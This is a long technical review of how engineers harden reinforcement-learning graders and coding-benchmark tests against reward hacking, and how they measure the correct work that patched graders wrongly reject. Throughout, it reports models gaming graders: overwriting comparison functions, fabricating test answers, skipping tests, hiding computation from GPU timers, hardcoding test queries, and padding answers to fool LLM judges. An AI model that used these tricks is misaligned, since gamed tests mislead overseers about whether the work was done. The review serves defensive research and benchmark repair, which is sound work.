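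On KernelBench, where the June trial had lost every honest solution, the revised method lost almost none. Zeng and colleagues used 53 tasks and a stricter standard that required honest programs to reach 95 percent of the reference's speed. Between the container step and the final version, each of the three models lost three accepted attempts out of 159. The fixers still exchanged ideas between tasks, but through written notes, and any defence a fixer adopted from the notes had to pass the checks again on its own task. This prevented the unchecked re-import that had undone the repair in June.

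### Patches that draw new exploits

After a grader is patched, the next exploit often targets the patch itself. Zeng and colleagues describe this on a Terminal Bench task involving astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A repaired grader compared results using a helper function from NumPy, a numerical library. The attacker disabled that function, so the fixer wrote an independent one. The attacker then overwrote the new function while the tests were running, and the fixer moved the comparisons directly into the test code. In further attacks, the attacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests, or ended the program early. The fixer responded by checking correctness independently and requiring every test to run to completion.

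A single repair of the same task had kept the vulnerable NumPy function. When Opus 5 could read the grader, it defeated that version in all three attempts but did not defeat the final version from the loop in any attempt.

A chain of patches like this can be safe for legitimate solutions if each patch tests behaviour or protects the grader's own code, so Zeng and colleagues told their fixers to prefer testing behaviour to searching for forbidden text. On a KernelBench task about averaging, one attack saved a correct result and returned it during timing. The fixer gave the program a new input for every timed run rather than banning stored results, which legitimate programs may use for other purposes. All five patches on that task passed both the replay and a fresh solve.

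In a later test, Opus still exploited the final grader by moving the computation to the CPU, where the GPU timer did not record it. The loop had already marked the task as robust because its own attacker had failed three times. Those failures show only that one attacker with a limited budget found no exploit, and stronger models will probably find exploits in some tasks that pass this check.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a wider set of benchmarks. It describes BenchJack, a tool that searches benchmarks for exploits and can work with a model that patches them. One round of patching stopped nearly all of the original exploits on ten benchmarks, but after a new search, attack success had fallen by more than half on only four. Those four already had better isolation and more structured scoring. These are attack rates, so they don't show how many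 legitimate solutions the patches rejected.

Patching exploits during training can also make later ones harder to notice. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained a model in simulated social systems, such as credit card rules, and added new rules to close the loopholes it found. The model kept finding loopholes through 100 iterations. Its later outputs often used the same underlying trick but looked more compliant, because many of the new rules addressed only the trick's visible form. Those environments are very different from software tests, but the result suggests that a series of narrow patches could add restrictions without removing the exploit.

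### What a lower solve rate can mean

The legitimate solve rate can fall without a rise in the false-negative rate. Suppose a model makes 100 honest attempts, of which 80 are correct, and a lax grader accepts those 80 and 10 incomplete ones. A patch that rejects only the incomplete attempts lowers the solve rate from 90 to 80 percent without rejecting any correct work. Both trials score honest attempts by reward, so part of each fall could come from removing passes that the model had not earned.

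Zhong and colleagues partly tested whether unearned passes explain the loss on Terminal Bench. A judge model read the accepted honest attempts and flagged five as not legitimate. Zhong and colleagues checked these by hand and found that one flag was a mistake and the other four were borderline. With all five excluded, hardening lowered the solve rate from 75.2 to 64.8 percent, almost the same drop as in the main run. Unearned passes therefore explain little of that loss, unless the judge missed many of them.

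They may matter more where the loss is smaller. Against the pooled baseline, the same filter reduced the loss from 14.5 to 13.2 points for the full method and from 6.7 to 4.4 for the version without sharing. It turned a loss of 2.2 points into a gain of 1.0 for the version whose attacker could not read the grader.

Zeng and colleagues did not have honest attempts judged in this way. Unearned passes are unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between hardening with and without checks. For them to do so, Opus would have had to submit faulty work in a fifth of its attempts, and the full loop, which blocked exploits nearly as well, would have had to accept nearly all of it. The losses on SETA are harder to interpret because some of the original graders accepted fabricated reports or files that contained only an expected marker. Honest but incomplete work could have passed these shallow tests before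 hardening and failed afterwards.

In both trials the fixer could edit the task environment as well as the tests. If it removes a tool to stop an attack, an honest solver may be unable to finish the task, and the grader then correctly rejects the incomplete result. The solve rate falls as it would if the grader had started rejecting correct solutions, but relaxing the tests would not help.

A steady solve rate can also hide regressions if newly accepted solutions offset them. Apart from the KernelBench half of the June trial, both trials collected new attempts for each version of the grader, so their published rates can't be used to detect these offsetting changes. Replaying stored solutions can detect them, but only for approaches already recorded. A training run produces many more approaches, and Reflection AI searched its rollouts for nearly identical fixes that had received different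 grades.

Neither trial trained a policy on the hardened tasks, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work. The models that tested the graders made a few attempts and received no reward to learn from. A policy in training would get feedback on thousands of attempts, so it might adapt to a narrower grader by learning the solutions it still accepts, as policies did in the experiments with artificial format rules. The same feedback would help it find any remaining exploits. Even after the full loop, a model that could read the grader successfully attacked 71.6 percent of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks at least once, and a model without hints successfully attacked 17.6 percent.

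## Added tests in coding tasks: audits and repairs

The hardening trials evaluated graders by how many honest attempts they accepted. Researchers have also examined individual tests in coding tasks, which shows more precisely why a correct fix fails.

Most of this work uses tasks modelled on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in public Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the repair, so they catch damage to other features. A fix earns the reward only if it passes every test, so one faulty test is enough to reject a correct fix.

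### Two ways to reject a correct fix

Suppose an issue describes a booking program that lets two people reserve the same room for the same hour. A policy cheats by refusing bookings only for the room number used in the existing test. An engineer then adds two tests, consulting the reference solution while writing them.

One test calls `find_overlap`, a helper function defined in the reference solution. A submitted fix that compares the times inside the booking function works just as well, but it fails because the test requires the helper, which is only an implementation detail.

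The other test checks that the program suggests the next free hour after it refuses a booking. The reference solution does this, but the requirement isn't in the issue. A fix that only refuses the second booking does everything the issue requires but fails this test.

Both tests block the cheat and both pass on the reference solution, so an engineer who checked only those two things would keep them.

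### Faults in the original tests

Many coding tasks contain these faults before anyone hardens them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for unfair tests. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

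The audit found material faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests enforced particular implementation details, and in 18.8 percent they checked behaviour that the problem description left out. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

In one problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error. In a problem from sympy, an algebra library, the original developers fixed three bugs in one function at once. The task describes only one bug, but the tests cover all three.

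The 138 problems were ones that a strong model often failed, so faulty tests were probably more common among them than in the rest of the benchmark. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the share for the whole set would be 16.4 percent. A correct fix can sometimes pass a narrow test by luck, so the 59.4 percent figure is not a false-negative rate.

A model can also pass narrow tests from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. Narrow tests in a training set could therefore reward a policy for remembering the original repair and give no reward to one that works out its own.

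OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Model-based investigators, whose findings a researcher reviewed, then judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken.

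Some of those faults let incomplete fixes pass instead of rejecting correct ones. The engineers called this the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the investigators in 4.1 percent. Roughly 23 to 25 percent had a different main fault, mostly over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions.

None of these faults came from patching an exploit. OpenAI traces many of them to tests that developers wrote to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. A correct fix that fails the hardened tests may therefore have failed the original ones too.

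### Repairing the tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The table sorts these 480 tasks by the fault the main edit addressed.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something missing from the instruction | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Grading setup or environment decides the score | 228 | 19 |
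| Instruction gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Missing requirements, contradictions and broken grading setups can all make a correct fix fail, and together they account for 403 of the 480 tasks. But most of the 228 repairs to grading setups only adjusted scripts and other grading files, for example so that the grader ran the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. Such a repair doesn't mean that a correct fix had failed.

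Language models flagged 200 tasks in the final round of auditing, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which flags were right. One model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution. Another examined failed attempts by strong coding agents and found 39 tasks the first had missed.

One repaired task concerned a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The instruction was to fall back on the application's folder name if the proper name could not be read. Two agents did this and reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample", because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending. After the engineers added this detail to the instruction, five systems solved the task, which no earlier configuration had done.

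Dan and colleagues never changed a test to fit an instruction, because they thought weaker tests would change what the benchmark measures. If a test depended on how the reference solution was written, they discarded the task, since putting that detail in the instruction would have given the solution away. To check a new instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference wrote a solution from the text alone. The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests, so each repaired task has a second correct solution written independently of the reference.

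The maintainers of Terminal Bench more often changed the tests. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe repairing 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 to produce version 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the instruction did not match the tests, even though reviewers had checked the benchmark and tested it for exploits before release. Buchanan and colleagues argue that adding the grader's requirements to an instruction reveals part of the solution, whereas relaxing the test keeps the task as hard as its designer intended.

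Some of these repairs raised pass rates substantially. On a task called polyglot-c-py, the maintainers changed only the tests, and the average pass rate across agents rose from 5 to 80 percent. On sam-cell-seg, they changed both the tests and the instruction, and the average rose from 0 to 53.3 percent. Five tasks of this kind accounted for about 63 percent of the total change in pass rates among the repaired tasks.

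Other repairs made the grader stricter. On overfull-hbox, a broken setup had left the old grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the new one rejects. The pass rate fell from 53.3 to 36.7 percent after the repair. On query-optimize, the grader required agents to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this. The maintainers kept the rule and added it to the instruction.

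Either approach can work for a benchmark. When an engineer has just added a test to a training task, relaxing the test has the advantage of leaving the instruction unchanged, so outputs that were correct before the patch remain correct.

Fixing unfair rejections does not stop exploits. After the repair of SWE-bench Pro, Rajan attacked 100 of the remaining tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that 23 still accepted an exploit. One submitted fix was supposed to rewrite database queries but was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Blocking it requires another test, which could also reject correct fixes.

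### When protection breaks a task

Measures that protect tests from tampering can also cause a grader to reject correct work. The new grader for SWE-bench Pro restores test data files to their original state before it runs the hidden tests. Six reference solutions change such files for good reasons, so Dan and colleagues had to make exceptions for them. They could do this because they knew what the references change. If a policy's correct fix for another task depends on editing a test data file, it gets no exception and would fail.

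*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem after cutting off network access and deleting each project's later history. This stopped agents from copying the official repair, but it also affected the reference solutions and made a few tasks impossible to grade. Removing these tasks and a few with unrelated defects left 483 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems.

In both cases running the reference solution can reveal the fault. It can do the same for a badly written test.

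### Tests written to block an exploit

Rajan measured how often a language model writes such a test. The November 2026 version of the audit covers 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that seemed worth repairing. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, received an exploit for each task and wrote tests meant to make the exploit fail.

A program that Rajan calls the gate checked every new test against the reference solution. It inserted the test into the project's test file, applied the reference solution, and ran the test with the project's usual tools. If the test failed, the program discarded it and prompted the model for another, with more randomness in the sampling.

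The gate checked 111 tests, of which 105 gave a clear result. The reference solution passed 40 of these and failed 65 (61.9 percent). If an engineer had added three such tests to a task without checking them, and the failures were independent, the reference solution would have passed all three less than 6 percent of the time.

Rajan examined six failing tests from an earlier run and found a clear bug in each. One supplied the same argument twice, and another expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them. Bugs like these are more obvious than a narrow requirement and cause tests to reject nearly every solution, so an engineer would probably notice them soon after training resumed.

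The 61.9 percent may overstate how badly the model writes tests. On three of the 11 tasks, the original audit had mistaken the correct fix for an exploit, so any test that blocked this supposed exploit would also reject the reference solution. The gated run used newly generated exploits, so it is unclear how many of the 65 failures happened for this reason.

A model judge decided whether each test that passed the gate would block its exploit. Rajan then ran the tests to see whether the judge was right. The table counts the tests that the judge approved and whose effect could be determined by running them.

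| | Blocks the exploit, accepts the reference | Rejects the reference | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run without the gate | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| Three runs with the gate | 26 | 0 | 16 |

Without the gate, the judge approved 14 tests that reject a known correct solution. With the gate, the judge was wrong on 16 of 42 tests (38 percent), but every mistake was approving a test that blocked nothing. Such a test doesn't reject correct solutions, but it leaves the engineer believing that an open exploit is closed.

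Running the tests confirmed repairs on at most two of the eight tasks that really had exploits. A mistake in Rajan's pipeline partly explains this poor result. The gated runs had read the exploits from a file that a later run had overwritten, and the pipeline raised no error. Of the 20 exploits, 19 differed from the ones Rajan had verified.

Rajan later counted a repair only if its test, when run, passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong fix. The public dataset SWE-smith includes the attempts used to train an open coding agent. Among these attempts, models identified 324 wrong fixes that the original tests had accepted. The new pipeline produced a test that met both conditions for 290 of them. It also produced tests for all nine wrong fixes in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces dataset.

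The model calls were cheap: $3.60 for the gated repair run, $2.51 for the entire audit of the NVIDIA sample, and $45.88 for the programs that compared SWE-smith fixes with their references. But all the labels marking fixes as wrong came from models, and no person checked them.

### What the reference solution cannot show

Running the reference solution is necessary but not sufficient, as the KernelBench trial showed. The pylint test that imports `get_annotation` would also pass this check, because its reference solution defines that function.

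Rajan's comparison of SWE-smith fixes with their references gives an idea of how many alternatives are at risk. Rajan took 873 fixes that had passed their tests and ran each one alongside its reference on new inputs. Of these, 530 gave a different answer from the reference on at least one input, and 169 did so on a case that the issue describes.

A model reviewer judged 60 of those 169 fixes wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included the order of results, their formatting, and random draws. Exact tests built from the reference's answers on these cases would have rejected the 91 harmless fixes along with the 60 wrong ones, and the gate would have accepted every such test. The exact split is uncertain, since a second model reviewer judged 32 more of the fixes wrong.

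The risk probably grows when a task leaves more room for design. In SWE-smith, the reference solution usually reverses a small, deliberately inserted bug. R2E-Gym, another training set, uses real changes from software projects. In R2E-Gym, 59 percent of fixes gave answers that differed from the reference only outside the cases in the issue, compared with 41 percent in SWE-smith.

Regrading fixes that an earlier grader accepted measures wrongful rejections more directly. On eight tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Rajan ran new tests on all 437 submitted fixes that had passed the old ones. The new tests rejected 31. Model reviewers had already confirmed that 12 of these were wrong, and no one has reviewed the other 19. If all 19 were correct, and so were the 406 that still passed, the new tests would have rejected about 4.5 percent of the correct fixes that the old tests accepted. The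 sample is small, but it suggests that carefully checked tests can block wrong fixes while rejecting few correct ones.

### Strengthening whole benchmarks

Several projects have strengthened tests across a whole benchmark, usually to catch wrong fixes that had inflated the scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first generates tests for code that the existing tests miss, then creates plausible but wrong fixes and adds tests that expose them. On SWE-bench Verified, this method strengthened the tests for 50.2 percent of tasks, and the new tests rejected 19.78 percent of the fixes that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent.

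Yu and colleagues describe one in five of the "solved" fixes as incorrect, which attributes the new rejections to mistakes in the submitted code. The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) also used a language model to write additional tests, and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. The headline figures from both projects count weak tests or rejected fixes, not the share of correct alternatives that still pass, so they can't show how much of a falling score comes from the new tests rejecting correct fixes.

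The share of passing fixes judged wrong can depend heavily on the standard used. Rajan reports that TestJack, a tool that keeps a generated test only if the reference solution passes it, rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts on DeepSWE. Rajan's review of 1,344 passing fixes on the same benchmark confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. The two audits used different attempts, and Rajan's count is a lower bound because a fix counted as wrong only if it differed from the reference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. Of the 1,344 fixes, 542 (about 40 percent) met the first condition, so tests that copied the reference's answers could have rejected them.

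*SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks tests written by language models for both kinds of error, after removing tasks whose own tests are weak or depend on the implementation. According to Rajan, it found that only 9.21 percent of the models' test suites both accepted correct fixes and rejected incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* also warns that generated tests may cover behaviour that the official tests do not, so some apparent errors may reflect gaps in the official tests.

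BenchGuard, a tool presented in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), looks for faulty tasks but does not strengthen tests. A language model compares the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment, and reports contradictions among them. It can also use agents' solutions as evidence when available. But the core audit relies on the task's definition, so it doesn't establish that correct alternative solutions pass.

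Liu and colleagues set a stricter rule for the tests they added. Each test had to pass on the reference solution, and every check in it had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, never from how the reference was written. This addresses both faults in the booking example, since neither the helper function nor the suggested hour follows from the issue. However, the rule doesn't measure how many correct alternative solutions pass the tests.

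### What stricter tests buy in training

Liu and colleagues also measured whether strengthened tests produce a better policy. They began with 17,861 tasks from three public datasets, whose tests all failed on the original code and passed on the reference solution. A model then wrote plausible wrong fixes and ran them through the grader. On 5,351 tasks, at least one wrong fix earned the full reward.

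The same audit found faults in the original tasks that can cause correct work to be rejected. Another 4,028 tasks had tests that were too restrictive or checked the wrong thing, and Liu and colleagues dropped them. They kept a further 1,233 after rewriting the issues to include what the tests required.

They strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the tasks with loose tests. On 4,889 of these tasks, they trained Qwen3.5-4B once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1 percent of held-out SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5 percent in 350 steps.

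The policy appeared to learn fewer of its training tasks with the stronger tests. A task counts as mastered when all eight rollouts in a group pass. By step 250, the policy had mastered 29.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 40.9 percent under the original tests. Liu and colleagues take the gap as an estimate of how much of the mastery under the original tests was false.

False negatives would widen the same gap. If a stronger test wrongly rejected 10 percent of correct fixes at random, a policy that always solved the task would pass all eight attempts in a group only 43 percent of the time. The better held-out score shows that the stronger tests helped overall in this comparison, but it doesn't show that they rejected only wrong fixes. Most comparisons in the paper use only one training run per condition, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

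A more carefully controlled experiment found almost no benefit from hardening the tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared GRPO training on the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, with training on a hardened set. The analysis plan was public before the experiment began, and the comparison used five random seeds and three model families. Rajan reports a difference of 0.20 percentage points in held-out accuracy.

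The choice of tasks may explain why the results differ. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks where a wrong fix was known to pass the original tests, so every task had a flaw for stronger tests to correct. The MBPP problems varied in how many wrong answers their original tests let through, and are far shorter than repairs to a real software project.

The hardened tests may also have rejected correct code. For one model family, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an audit of every output that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only about half were wrong, which suggests that the hardened tests rejected a good deal of acceptable code. The audit covered only these disputed outputs, so it doesn't give a false-negative rate. But it could help explain the tiny difference in accuracy, because the hardened tests may have withheld about as many deserved rewards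 as undeserved ones.

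## Field practice: finding correct work that a new grader rejects

Engineers who patch a grader during a training run have far more outputs to check than benchmark maintainers, who can review every disputed task before they release a new version. Reflection AI, for example, generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks while training its Beam model.

Several developers' case reports describe how they look for grading faults under these conditions, but the reports have no controls. The developers usually changed many things at once and did not train a comparison model. The reports therefore help identify which faults occur and which checks are practical, but they can't establish how much any check improved the policy. None gives the share of correct work that a particular grader patch newly rejected.

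Such patches are probably frequent. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed people who build training environments, reward hacking was among their main concerns. The interviewees said preventing it takes extensive iteration on environments and tasks, and each iteration can introduce a grader regression.

### Patches made during a run

During the Beam run, Reflection AI patched its grader by updating the instructions for the judge it used to detect cheating as the policy found new exploits. A flagged rollout received the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length, so no one could identify a false alarm from the reward alone.

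Reflection AI gives no false-alarm rate for this judge. An engineer could measure the effect of each update by running the old and new instructions on the same stored fixes and checking which verdicts changed. This would be fairly easy because the judge received only the final submitted fix, not the steps that led to it.

Another patch in the Beam project withheld part of the reward from correct answers that were hedged. To train the model to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, Reflection AI used five reward levels that depended partly on confidence, which the judge inferred from the answer's wording. The policy learned to exploit the judge. Reflection AI then switched to three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer, and 0 for a wrong answer. It also instructed the judge to penalise answers that listed several possibilities and to treat a hedged answer as declining.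 A correct but hedged answer had ranked second of the five levels, above declining, but after the change it received 0.5, the same as declining.

For web searches, Reflection AI used a length limit to discourage hedging. An answer received 0 before any judge read it if it did not match the reference exactly and was longer than both 150 characters and 4.5 times the length of the reference. This rule also rejects a correct answer inside a long explanation. The policy can easily learn to write less, so the harm is probably temporary, as it was when Egashira and colleagues penalised a common LaTeX marker.

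Some defences undo the suspicious action and then grade the rest of the work. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that agents edited test files at rates between 2.4 and 19.4 percent. Its developers withheld the tests until grading and reverted any edits to test files. Programmers often add a test when they fix a bug, so a rule that denied reward to any solution that touched a test file could have rejected honest work. The developers also reduced each project's history to a single commit while the agent worked, then restored the full history before grading. Restoring it should avoid some of the failures that Liu and colleagues found after deleting project histories.

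### Hard tasks and broken graders

If no solution to a problem ever earns a reward, the problem may be too hard, or its grader may be rejecting everything. Reflection AI lists several faults that make a task look harder than it is, including missing context, unreachable websites, and overly strict limits on time or memory. In competitive programming, a time limit set for C++ can be impossible to meet in Python. Reflection AI therefore generated Python reference solutions and stopped using a task for Python if the reference solution ran unusually slowly.

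Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. This advice is for evaluation, where engineers can run a strong model many times. A training group has far fewer attempts. A policy that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of failing all eight attempts in a group, but only a 0.6 percent chance of failing all 100. Engineers should therefore combine a problem's results over several training steps before they suspect the grader. If the policy is weak, they also need to try a stronger model.

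Reflection AI used a strong model to screen its terminal tasks and discarded those the model repeatedly failed. It acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. The filter protects the training run from broken tasks, but it also removes valid hard ones and doesn't identify what is wrong with the broken ones.

For science questions, Reflection AI used a more informative check before training. A model attempted each question several times, and the judge used in training graded the attempts. Another model then reviewed the question, the reference answer and the grades together:

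- If several attempts agreed with one another but not with the reference, the reference was probably wrong.
- If a rejected answer was defensible under another reading, the question was ambiguous.
- If equivalent answers received different grades, the judge was unreliable.

Failures that fit none of these patterns were more likely to mean that the problem was hard. An engineer could run the same review on problems whose solutions stop earning rewards after a grader patch.

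Clarifying the question can reduce false rejections without loosening the grader. Reflection AI found that judges were inconsistent when the reference was 3.5 m/s and a model answered 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s, so it rewrote such questions to specify the precision, the units and any constants. It also loosened Math-Verify by adding support for more notations, such as European-style intervals, which reduced false negatives. It tightened the checker by using different parsers for numerical and symbolic answers, which removed some false positives.

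For software tasks, Reflection AI had an "ambiguity judge" look for test requirements that the problem statement and visible code did not justify. Where practical, the judge wrote an alternative solution that met the visible requirements and ran it to show that the tests rejected it. An engineer can examine that solution instead of relying on the judge's assessment.

Correct work can also fail because of the environment. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W draws on experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and describes a sales agent that uses a simulated customer database. Under heavy load, the database returns information that is several minutes old. The agent makes sensible decisions based on that information, is punished for them, and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

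Auriel W recommends reading rollouts to separate the model's failures from the environment's, and excluding faulty rollouts before they affect the policy. *LEGO-RL* similarly reports a failed setup as an error, not as a reward of 0. Auriel W also suggests fixing the environment first if it causes more than 5 percent of rollouts to fail. This threshold is a rule of thumb from experience, without data to support the exact figure. It can also miss a fault that makes only a few problems impossible.

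### Testing a grader with altered answers

Before using a grader in training, engineers can test it on answers they already know to be correct or incorrect. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaia2* for a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Each task has reference actions, such as sending a particular message. The grader compares the agent's actions with these, using exact checks for details such as an email's identifier and a language model for message text.

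When Froger and colleagues used this grader for reinforcement learning, the policy found an exploit in search tasks, which require only a final message to the user. It filled the message with increasingly complicated code, and the grader's language model accepted these messages even though they contained no useful answer. Froger and colleagues report that adding a check on the message's style stopped the exploit.

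They also altered the reference actions in ways that should either preserve or destroy their correctness, and ran the results through the grader. This resembles Xin's rewrites of mathematical answers. Froger and colleagues warn that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what an agent does, so they also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand. The grader rejected 5 percent of the successful runs. When either of two other language models made the flexible comparisons, it rejected 11 percent. Replacing the judge model can therefore make a grader stricter even if its instructions stay the same. Froger and colleagues do not report acceptance rates before and after they added the style check, so it is unknown how much correct work the check causes the grader to reject.

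Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tests graders by *fuzzing*, or generating many unusual inputs to find faults. Ray's program generates answers with known labels, gives each one to a loose grader and a strict one, and records both verdicts. It counts false positives, false negatives, and how often the graders disagree. For existing checkers, Ray reports the acceptance rate and the coverage, the share of answers the grader can parse.

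| Checker | Incorrect answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | All answers accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50% | 90% |
| Stricter algebra-based checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40% | 76% |
| jsonschema (for tool calls) | 0 of 80 | No correct answers tested | 0% | 0% |

The jsonschema result shows why coverage matters. The checker accepted no incorrect tool calls, but only because it could not parse any inputs. The test set contained no correct calls, so Ray reports the false-negative rate as not applicable instead of 0.

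Ray interprets the algebra-based checker's lower acceptance and coverage as a tradeoff for its strictness. In this test, however, the checker accepted all 40 correct answers, and the drop in acceptance came entirely from the 10 labeled incorrect. Those 10 gave the right value in ordinary prose but lacked the final-answer format that Ray's reference grader requires, so whether they were really incorrect depends on whether the policy was told to use that format. If it wasn't, an engineer might have to count them as correct, and the stricter checker would then have a false-negative rate of 10 in 50, or 20 percent.

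Ray also added checks one at a time to see which ones removed false positives. In mathematics, requiring a marker for the final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83.3 to 23.3 percent. Adding a check for contradictory answers left the rate unchanged, and tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to 0. An engineer who also recorded the correct answers lost to each new check could identify checks that reject honest work without removing any false positives. Ray's tests used generated answers and simple simulated learners, so they do not measure what a language model in training would produce.

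### Comparing the old and new graders

Generated answers help find particular faults, but stored rollouts give a better estimate of how much of the policy's own work a patch rejects. The following procedure combines Ray's paired verdicts, the replay of stored solutions from the hardening trials, and Reflection AI's reviews of its rollouts. No one has tested the full procedure in a controlled training experiment.

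1. **Freeze a set of rollouts.** Choose them at random from recent training, before any filter removes groups with equal rewards. Store the final output, any files the grader needs, and the exact instruction the policy received.
2. **Run both graders.** Grade every rollout with the old and new versions under the same conditions. Run the old version twice to find verdicts that change by chance.
3. **List the changed verdicts.** Keep new rejections separate from new acceptances, and record crashes and timeouts separately from both.
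4. **Judge a random sample.** Ask a person or another model to decide whether each output is correct under the original instruction, without showing either grader's verdict.
5. **Group the changes.** Count them by problem and by the reason for rejection, such as an unreadable answer, a failed test or a suspected exploit.
6. **Repair and repeat.** If the new grader rejects correct work, narrow the responsible rule. Then rerun both the stored rollouts and the known exploits, since relaxing a rule can reopen an exploit.

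Running the old grader twice matters because some graders give different verdicts on the same output. Reflection AI required each terminal task's reference solution to pass five times in a row. This removes very unreliable graders, but a grader that wrongly rejects the reference 10 percent of the time would still pass 59 percent of the time.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer regrades 10,000 stored rollouts after patching an exploit. The old grader accepted 6,000 and the new one accepts 5,400, all of them among the original 6,000.

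| | New grader accepts | New grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader accepts | 5,400 | 600 |
| Old grader rejects | 0 | 4,000 |

The total of 600 changed verdicts doesn't show how many are exploits the patch correctly blocked and how many are regressions. The engineer draws 100 of them at random, and an independent judge finds that 30 of the rejected solutions are correct. This suggests that about 180 of the 600 are regressions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 130 to 240.

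The new grader still accepts 5,400 rollouts. If these are all correct, the old grader accepted about 5,580 correct rollouts, and the patch rejects 180 of them:

180 / (5,400 + 180) = 3.2 percent

Assuming that all 5,400 are correct makes little difference here. If only 90 percent were, the share would rise to 3.6 percent. The share is not the new grader's full false-negative rate, because it covers only correct work that the old grader accepted and leaves out any correct rollouts among the 4,000 that both graders reject.

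Even if the judge had found no correct rollouts in the sample, the patch could still cause regressions. If 3 percent of the changed verdicts were regressions, a sample of 100 would contain none about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). Finding no regressions in 100 changed verdicts therefore puts the upper limit on the true rate at nearly 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the engineer would need to check about 300 changed verdicts and find no regressions.

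Sampling the changed verdicts gives a much tighter limit than sampling from all correct solutions, for the same amount of judging. A limit of 3 percent on the 600 changed verdicts is about 18 regressions, or 0.3 percent of the correct work that the old grader accepted. If the engineer had instead run 100 randomly chosen correct solutions through the new grader and seen no rejections, the patch could still be rejecting almost 3 percent of all correct work.

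### The same total on fewer problems

The estimate of 180 regressions doesn't show how much learning signal the policy loses. Suppose the 10,000 rollouts come from 625 problems with 16 attempts each, so the old grader accepted an average of 9.6 attempts per problem.

If the regressions are spread evenly, 180 problems each lose one accepted attempt. Almost all of these problems still have several accepted attempts, and training can still reinforce correct work on every problem. The wrongly rejected attempts add noise, and if they share a style, the policy may stop using it.

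If all 180 fall on 20 problems, each problem loses nine accepted attempts, which may well be the only correct solutions the policy found there. Those problems would then produce no successful rollouts and no learning signal, although the overall regression rate would still be 3.2 percent.

A random sample can miss some of these problems. If an engineer draws 100 of the 600 changed verdicts, there is about a 19 percent chance that the sample includes none of a given broken problem's nine regressions, so it would miss about four of the 20 broken problems on average. The engineer should therefore also list every problem that lost all its accepted rollouts and have at least one rejected rollout from each judged separately.

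Concentrated regressions also make results on new problems harder to predict. The interval of 130 to 240 applies only to the 600 verdicts in this set. If each problem had the same independent chance of breaking, another batch of 625 could easily contain 12 or 29 broken problems instead of 20.

### What the comparison can miss

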